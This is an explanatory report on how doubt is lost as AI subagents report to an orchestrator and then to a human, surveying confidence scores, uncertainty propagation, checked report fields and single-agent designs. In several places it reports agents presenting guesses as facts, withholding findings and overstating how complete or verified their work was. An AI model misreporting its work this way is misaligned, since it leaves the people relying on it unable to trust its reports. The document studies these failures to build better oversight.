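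An orchestrator could score perfectly on a test of its own honesty and still mislead the human, because it may faithfully repeat a subagent's report of "certified" that left out a doubt. To test the last hand-off, researchers would need to plant a failure in a subagent's run, then check whether the subagent's report mentions it and whether the message to the human does. This would show which agent left the failure out, which can't be determined by scoring the final message alone.

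Academic research has a similar gap. Mittal and colleagues looked for benchmarks, surveys, workshops and other signs of an established field for each of the 23 failures they examined. They found 23 items on unjustified confidence, more than for any other failure, but none was about an agent working on a user's behalf.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the part of Anthropic's June system card that covers 886 real sessions inside the company. In those sessions, Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched real coding sessions for agents that made their work sound more complete or better verified than it was. Such cases were rare, but the study calls them "non-negligible" because agents now write so much of the code that companies use. Neither source separates an orchestrator's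 own guesses from those it received from a subagent.

### A diagnosis marked "suspected"

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that helps clinicians interpret heart ultrasounds. In one example, a newborn's scan lacks Doppler measurements of blood flow. The system reports "suspected" patent ductus arteriosus, a condition in which a blood vessel near the heart fails to close after birth, with a belief score of 0.72. The clinician learns from this that the missing data prevented a definite diagnosis.

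In this design, the agents record each uncertainty in a shared registry instead of relying on the final message alone. Each entry includes the evidence, the risk and the decisions affected. The system first tries to reduce the uncertainty, for example by gathering more data or asking another agent to check. It calls in a clinician only when the remaining risk is above a preset limit or when expert agents keep disagreeing. The clinician then sees the recommendation along with the open questions, the evidence on both sides, the system's assumptions and what might happen if they act or wait.

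The clinician can resolve the doubt, accept it or add context. If someone makes the decision anyway, the registry marks the uncertainty as "expired" and links it to that decision. Anyone who reviews the case later can tell a doubt that a person knowingly accepted from one that nobody saw. Reviewers can't make that distinction from the supplier table.

The belief score is the weakest part of the message. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained on adults might report an unwarranted 95% confidence in a child's diagnosis, and a score of 0.72 could be just as misleading. The word "suspected" and the note about the missing measurements are more useful, because the clinician can tell from them what to do next. The paper's abstract mentions improved reliability, but the paper presents only a design with examples. It has no measurements of the system's performance, so it doesn't show whether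 clinicians made better decisions with the system or how often it interrupted them.

### Too many warnings

One objection to reporting every uncertainty is that people would stop reading. Web searches routinely turn up old, partial or contradictory information, and a manager who received all of it would be redoing the subagents' work.

Current users rarely complain about unnecessary questions. Mittal and colleagues found 81 failures on Reddit in which an agent asked one, and 276 in which it should have asked a question but didn't. Survey participants also rated needless questions as one of the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. But this evidence comes from agents that leave most of their doubts unreported. It shows that people would accept more warnings than they get now, but not how many more. Participants who find one unnecessary question harmless might object if agents asked them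 often.

Suppose the manager has 50 suppliers to vet, the subagents raise three caveats about each, and six of the 150 caveats are important enough to change a decision. The manager has time to follow up ten. If the manager picks ten at random, they will find an average of 0.4 important ones. If the orchestrator first cuts the list to 20 and keeps five of the important six, ten random picks will find an average of 2.5. That is about six times as many, even though the orchestrator discarded one important caveat.

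All of this gain comes from the orchestrator's judgment. If it chose its 20 caveats at random, the manager would again find 0.4 and would not see 130 others. Unlike the subagents, the orchestrator heard the manager's remark about lapsed certificates, so it should know that an expiry date matters more than an old price list. It can use that knowledge only if the subagents report their minor caveats to it. It therefore makes sense for subagents to tell the orchestrator more than the orchestrator tells the human, within the limits of the orchestrator's context.

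Many warnings can also be merged. If the official register was down all afternoon, 50 subagents will each report that it did not load, but the manager needs to read this only once. A single note that nobody could check any of the certificates against the register is more informative than 50 separate ones, because it shows that the same weakness affects the whole table.

The objection is strongest against warnings that interrupt the reader. The wording in the ultrasound example is less intrusive because "suspected" is part of the diagnosis and needs no separate response. The orchestrator could do the same for the fourth supplier by replacing "certified" with "certificate expired, no renewal found". The manager could read that entry almost as quickly as the other four and would know which supplier to call.

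## Ways of carrying doubt upward and what they cost

An orchestrator can write "certificate expired, no renewal found" only if the subagent's doubt reaches it. Researchers have tried putting that doubt into the message as a number or a sentence, computing it from the subagent's run, and requiring agents to fill in fields that software can check. Developers can also train agents to report doubt, or use fewer agents so that less has to be passed on.

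### A confidence number beside each answer

The simplest way to pass doubt on is as a number. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested this in debates between three copies of a small open-weight model. The copies answered a question separately, then revised their answers over two more rounds, and a majority vote decided the final answer. After each round, software estimated each copy's uncertainty from the probabilities of its words and passed the estimates on with the answers.

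In the prompt method, each agent read the other agents' answers with a confidence from 1 to 10 beside each one. The attention method adjusted the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next word the model generates. The software divided the weights on each agent's answer by that agent's uncertainty, then rescaled them so that the answers together kept the same total weight. For example, if three answers would each get 20% of the weight and the second agent is half as unsure as the others, its answer gets 30% and the others get 15% each.

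The table shows average accuracy. The "perfect" signal, created for testing, used the answer key to mark every right answer as confident and every wrong one as unsure.

| Confidence signal | How agents received it | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 63% |
| Real (token entropy) | In the prompt | 54% | 63% |
| Real (token entropy) | Through attention | 55% | 64% |
| Perfect | In the prompt | 57% | 67% |
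| Perfect | Through attention | 67% | 72% |

With a real estimator, accuracy rose by at most two points, close to the margin of error. The estimator was weak, with an average AUROC of 0.627, but a better one would not have been enough for the prompt method. Mistral's accuracy rose by only four points even when every right answer was marked 10 and every wrong one 1. No score could have helped on questions where no agent had the right answer, but the attention method gained 14 points from the same information. The small models therefore often failed to use a reliable score in the prompt. Current models may well use such a score better, though the experiment can't show that.

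DebUnc's scores are also relative. The software scales them so that the group's average confidence is 5, so three equally unsure agents each get a 5, as do three equally sure ones. The scores can therefore help an agent choose which of its peers to believe, but they can't help it decide whether any of them should be believed. An orchestrator with a single report on the fourth supplier would learn nothing from the score, because the formula always gives a lone agent a 5.

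The attention method needs access to the model's inner workings, so developers can't use it with models they reach only through a company's interface. Even when the software reduces the weight of an answer, that answer can still influence how the model processes the ones that come after it in the prompt.

### A number, a sentence or an internal state

Shi and colleagues directly compared ways of passing on uncertainty. In the experiment with Qwen-1.5B and HotpotQA described earlier, a predictor that saw only the final answer did little better than chance at telling whether the model had been unsure. Other versions of the predictor also received an uncertainty score, a sentence describing the uncertainty, or the model's internal representation, which is the long list of numbers the model computes to produce its next word.

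| What accompanied the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70% |
| A score | 0.667 | 77% |
| A sentence | 0.785 | 79% |
| An internal representation | 0.874 | 89% |

Adding a sentence improved the AUROC more than three times as much as adding a score. This is encouraging for builders because any subagent can already write a sentence in its report. The subagent can also use the sentence to explain the source of its doubt, which it can't do with a score.

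However, the receiver in this experiment was a program that the researchers trained on labelled examples to predict whether the model's 20 answers to a question varied in meaning. Unlike an orchestrator, it never had to decide whether to check an answer or ask a question. The results therefore measure how much information about uncertainty a carrier contains. DebUnc's perfect scores show how much of such information a receiving model can leave unused.

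The accuracy figures are hard to interpret for another reason. When Shi and colleagues compared easy, medium and hard questions, the model was highly uncertain on about 79% of them. If the predictor faced the same mix, it could have matched the sentence's 79% accuracy by always answering "uncertain". The AUROC figures do not have this problem because they measure ranking.

Sending an internal representation is also much harder, because both agents need compatible models and the software needs access to the internals of both. A person can't read the representation, so Shi and colleagues recommend pairing it with a readable summary. They also propose simpler versions, such as converting the internal state into a risk score or a few extra inputs for the receiving model. The score would be easy to use, but it would again reduce several kinds of doubt to one number.

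### Adding up uncertainty over a whole run

A subagent may be unsure at step four of a twenty-step task and still write fluently at the end. Monitoring software can score the uncertainty at each step and attach the total to the subagent's report, so the subagent doesn't have to remember its doubt or put it into words.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the steps with this formula:

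$$u = \sqrt{\frac{(w_1u_1)^2 + (w_2u_2)^2 + \cdots + (w_nu_n)^2}{n}}$$

Here $u$ is the uncertainty of the whole run and $n$ is the number of steps. For step $i$, $u_i$ is the uncertainty, estimated from the probabilities the language model assigns to its words, and $w_i$ is a weight for how much that step matters. The weight depends on how far the agent has drifted from the question and how well the result of each action fits the action. A statistical model trained on hand-labelled examples uses these two measurements to judge whether the agent is on track, somewhat off it or far off it.

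Suppose the subagent's uncertainty is 0.2 when it opens the certificate, 0.8 when it fails to load the register, and 0.2 when it writes its answer. A method that uses only the last step gives 0.2. SAUP's formula gives 0.49 with equal weights, and 0.94 if the failed step has double the weight of the others.

The formula is a kind of average, so routine work dilutes a single bad step. If the subagent takes 20 steps and the register is again the only one at 0.8, the score with equal weights is 0.26. The failure matters as much as before, but the score has nearly halved. Doubling the weight of the failed step raises it only to 0.41.

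On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated reasoning steps, SAUP reached an AUROC of 0.787 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.599 for the best method that scores a single step. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA the gain was tiny, from 0.772 to 0.778, and the same formula without weights did slightly better, at 0.782. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-labelled examples are expensive and may not carry over to more complex tasks. They also assume that the software can measure each step's uncertainty accurately.

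*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) separates the uncertainty that arises within a step from the uncertainty the step inherits. If the subagent has already settled on the trade directory as its source, it may write "certified" with little uncertainty in that step. But if it could just as easily have relied on the expired certificate, and would then have written something else, its answer depends on a nearly arbitrary choice, which UProp counts as inherited uncertainty.

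UProp estimates inherited uncertainty by running the task several times and sampling alternative decisions at every step. The more the alternatives at one step differ, the more uncertainty later steps inherit from it. On a set of Linux tasks, UProp's average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven standard methods. On StrategyQA it was 0.628, compared with 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered the Linux scores by 4.4 to 6.7 points, which is good evidence that a step's history contains information missing from its wording.

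UProp needs a lot of compute. Its standard setting uses ten runs with ten samples per step, which comes to about 500 model outputs for a five-step task. With fewer samples, it still outperformed the other methods in most tests, but it needs more than one run, which is impractical if the subagent sends emails or changes files. It also compares decisions by their text, so two wordings of the same search can look like disagreement.

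### How far to trust these scores

Lin and colleagues did not test SAUP or UProp because both need data that a single recorded run doesn't contain. But their results for simpler scores give reason for caution. In one experiment, the model Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, and at every step it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right.

These estimates had an AUROC of 0.591. The current step number, which requires no insight into the model, reached 0.562. Multiplying the model's confidence in each step so far did best, at 0.630. This product can be badly wrong as a probability, as the coin example earlier showed, but it can still help an orchestrator decide which report to check first.

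The problem remained when the researchers repeated the test with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both the stated confidence and the product were clearly worse than the step number at predicting success, as measured by the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual outcome.

Qwen's errors also changed direction during a run. Its estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. Recalibrating all the estimates together cut the overall calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8 but hardly changed the overconfidence in the late steps. Only 15 runs lasted six steps, so the size of the late error is uncertain, but the drift appeared in all 5,000 of the researchers' resamples.

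This is a problem for an orchestrator because runs that reach the last step often fail. Only 13% of those 15 runs succeeded, compared with 77% of the runs that finished in three steps. A subagent's confidence is therefore least reliable on the runs where the orchestrator most needs it. The software could partly compensate by adding facts from the run's trace to the report, such as "used all six steps" or "two of five page loads failed", which require no estimate.

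### Letting uncertainty direct the work

A score has no effect unless the orchestrator uses it. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026) built HASSUM, a system whose orchestrator uses such scores. Each time a subagent answers, the software samples four more answers to the same prompt and computes two numbers, semantic entropy and semantic density. Semantic density measures how close together the answers are when another model converts each one into a point in space, and it tends to fall when answers are vague.

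If the density is at least 0.8 and the entropy at most 1.1, the orchestrator accepts the answer. Otherwise it usually asks the subagent again, tries a different one or consults several. The table compares HASSUM with an otherwise identical system that lacks the two numbers.

| Test | What it requires | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Refusing harmful requests | 25% | 61% |
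| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA | Unstated reasoning steps | 70% | 78% |
| IFBench | Following detailed instructions | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR | Long deductions | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | Legal knowledge | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue | Facts from several sources | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | Facts from several sources | 68% | 54% |

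The first two gains are large, and Knowlton and colleagues link them to subagents that gave vague or half-committed answers. The scores made results worse in the tests that required facts from several sources. There, the extra prompts mostly led subagents to repeat the same mistakes, and changed many right answers to wrong ones. Vetting a supplier is more like these tasks than the ones where HASSUM did well.

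The researchers ran most configurations only once. Their ablations changed one part of the system at a time, but none had the orchestrator repeat requests at random. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving subagents more attempts, which a developer could do without measuring uncertainty.

The limit on entropy is also lenient. An answer passes even if its five versions fall into groups of two, two and one by meaning, which gives an entropy of 1.055 with natural logarithms. The median score for the small subagents on StrategyQA is also 1.055, so a typical answer could pass with this much variation, though the groups may have differed in details rather than in their verdicts.

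Stronger models have the opposite problem. When the researchers replaced the small models with GPT-5.4, the answers became much more consistent and the median entropy fell almost to zero, but the system's accuracy stayed the same. An orchestrator whose subagents run on a current model might rarely receive a warning, and it would have little reason to take the lack of one as proof that an answer was right.

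### Fields that software can check

A subagent filling in a required field reports a fact instead of estimating its doubt. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial product that checks each hand-off before the next agent receives it. The developer writes a contract that lists the required fields and rules such as price limits, approved parties and values that must not change between agents. Ordinary code checks the messages, so the same message always gets the same verdict. In one simulated insurance claim, an agent passed on a payout of €1,310 when the contract allowed €810, and the check stopped the run before payment.

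A similar rule could have caught the problem with the fourth supplier. If the report had to include the certificate's expiry date, software could compare it with today's date and reject "certified" if the certificate had expired, even if neither agent had noticed. But a developer has to think of the rule beforehand, and somebody has to turn the manager's passing remark into a condition that code can test.

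Elina tested the product on six simulated workflows with planted faults, in 522 trials that all used Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. Elina withdrew that claim after finding that some of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a caught fault, then reviewed all 94 stops by hand. The check had stopped a planted fault in 45 of them and a real, unplanted fault in 13. In one, an agent legitimately could not determine a payout. The other 35 were false alarms on correct work.

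The table gives the change in the quality score compared with no checks. The third column leaves out stops that Elina's revised scoring could not link to a verified fault, and the last column counts those stops as failed work.

| Workflow | False alarms | Change without unexplained stops | Change if they count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 8 of 20 stops | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 17 of 22 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
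| Software development | 3 of 7 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 0 of 5 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 1 of 18 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 6 of 22 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The last column is a deliberately harsh measure, because a person could review a stopped run and let it continue. But reviewing takes someone's time, and in the hospital workflow about three in four stops would have wasted it. Early stops also reduced the cost of model calls by 17% to 53% in four of the workflows, once the unexplained stops were left out.

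Most of the false alarms came from a software fault. The checker carried over a strict setting from earlier trials, then failed to recognise the sources that agents had supplied. Elina has since fixed the fault, but has tested the fix only on saved outputs. Eight other false alarms occurred because the checker treated correct and complete answers, such as "no declared allergies", as missing information.

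A subagent's report form needs separate entries for "searched everything and found nothing", "searched part of the source", "could not search" and "could not determine". If the form requires an expiry date and accepts only dates, the easiest way for a subagent to finish is to guess. Even with a well-designed form, code can check that the subagent filled in "open questions", but not whether an answer of "none" is true.

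A developer can have the subagent pass on its evidence instead of describing it. If both agents share a filesystem, the subagent can save the certificate there and put the file's location in its report. This adds only a few tokens, and the orchestrator can open the file when something seems odd. In the experiment with separate specifications described earlier, passing on the originals worked better than combining the agents' probabilities.

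But the certificate doesn't help an orchestrator that never opens it, and opening every file would fill the orchestrator's context with the material that the subagents were supposed to keep out. A failed step may also leave no file. The folder would contain the expired certificate and the directory page, but nothing to show that the register did not load. A subagent could address both problems by quoting the line with the expiry date and listing the sources it failed to open.

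### Training agents to speak up

AgentAsk, the module that questions messages between agents, showed that training can change an agent's habits instead of working around them, as forms and scores do.

In October 2026 experiments with information rewards, agents became less likely to skip a clarifying question they needed to ask, but the rate at which they withheld information, as judged with the MAST taxonomy, stayed near 18.5%. One likely reason is that a missing question is easier to detect than withheld information. A trainer can remove a detail from the brief and check whether the agent asks for it. To penalise withholding, the trainer has to know what the agent had learned and whether another agent needed it. The supplier's subagent could learn to ask whether expiry dates matter and still leave out the date it found.

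*Ask Your Advisor*, also from October 2026, is about learning when to consult a stronger model. This also helps an orchestrator, because requests for advice appear in the trace. Software could report that the subagent asked for help with the fourth supplier and not with the others, even if its final message expressed equal confidence in all of them. However, a stronger model can only answer questions about the evidence it receives. That evidence would not show whether the manager accepts a supplier whose renewal is pending, so an agent that always turned to an advisor could get a confident answer to a question that only the manager can settle.

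### Doing without the hand-off

The other remedies try to preserve more of the doubt in a hand-off, but a builder can also remove the hand-off. Anthropic's 2026 advice includes merging subagents back into a single agent when the drawbacks of splitting the work outweigh the benefits.

There is a fairly strong case for using a single agent to preserve doubt. An agent that opens the expired certificate itself and has read the manager's remark has both facts in the same context. It also sees the register fail and can try another route. Single agents did better in the tests with blocked websites and divided documents, and He's formula predicts that each extra tier loses findings.

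A single agent can still fail to mention a doubt from its context in its final message, and coding agents often misreported their own work to developers. In long jobs, the expiry date may be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the agent fills in the table. The drift that Lin and colleagues found also occurred in an agent working alone, which became overconfident within six steps.

A single agent also gives up other benefits of separate contexts. Subagents can work in parallel and may keep misleading pages out of the orchestrator's context. Subagents that don't see one another's work are less likely to make the same mistakes than those that do. An agent that reviews its own answer starts from the reasoning that produced it.

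Whether to delegate depends largely on how much material there is and how closely the parts depend on one another. The manager's five certificates would probably fit easily in one context, so there is little reason to delegate them. With 500 suppliers, a single context would fill up long before the end, and the checks hardly depend on one another. A builder could then use subagents for the certificates but have the orchestrator itself open any that come back with an unusual date or a failed search.

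A fork in Claude Code inherits the whole conversation, which prevents the loss of uncertainty when work is handed to it. But it still reports back in a message, so it can leave out the expiry date like any other subagent.

### Doubt that no agent registered

A method for passing doubt upward can only pass on doubt that exists. In one of HASSUM's tests, the question was whether the founder of the University of Pittsburgh had much in common with the television judge Judith Sheindlin. The subagent wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder. When the orchestrator used only semantic entropy, it accepted the answer because the score of 1.01 was just under the maximum. When it used only density, the first answer scored 0.65 and the orchestrator asked again. The second answer still relied on the wrong founder, but the orchestrator accepted it because its score of 0.803 was just over the minimum.

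A richer way of carrying doubt wouldn't necessarily have helped. If a model makes the same mistake in all 20 of its attempts, Shi and colleagues' labels mark the wrong answer as certain, so even a method that recovered those labels perfectly would convey no doubt. A subagent that doesn't suspect an error has no reason to write a caveat or consult an advisor. A single agent with the whole job in its context could make the same mistake.

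The agent that added up half a sales file and reported the total "across all rows" had no doubt to pass on, because every number it had seen was correct. Comparing the number of rows the tool returned with the number in the file would have caught the error, however sure the agent was.
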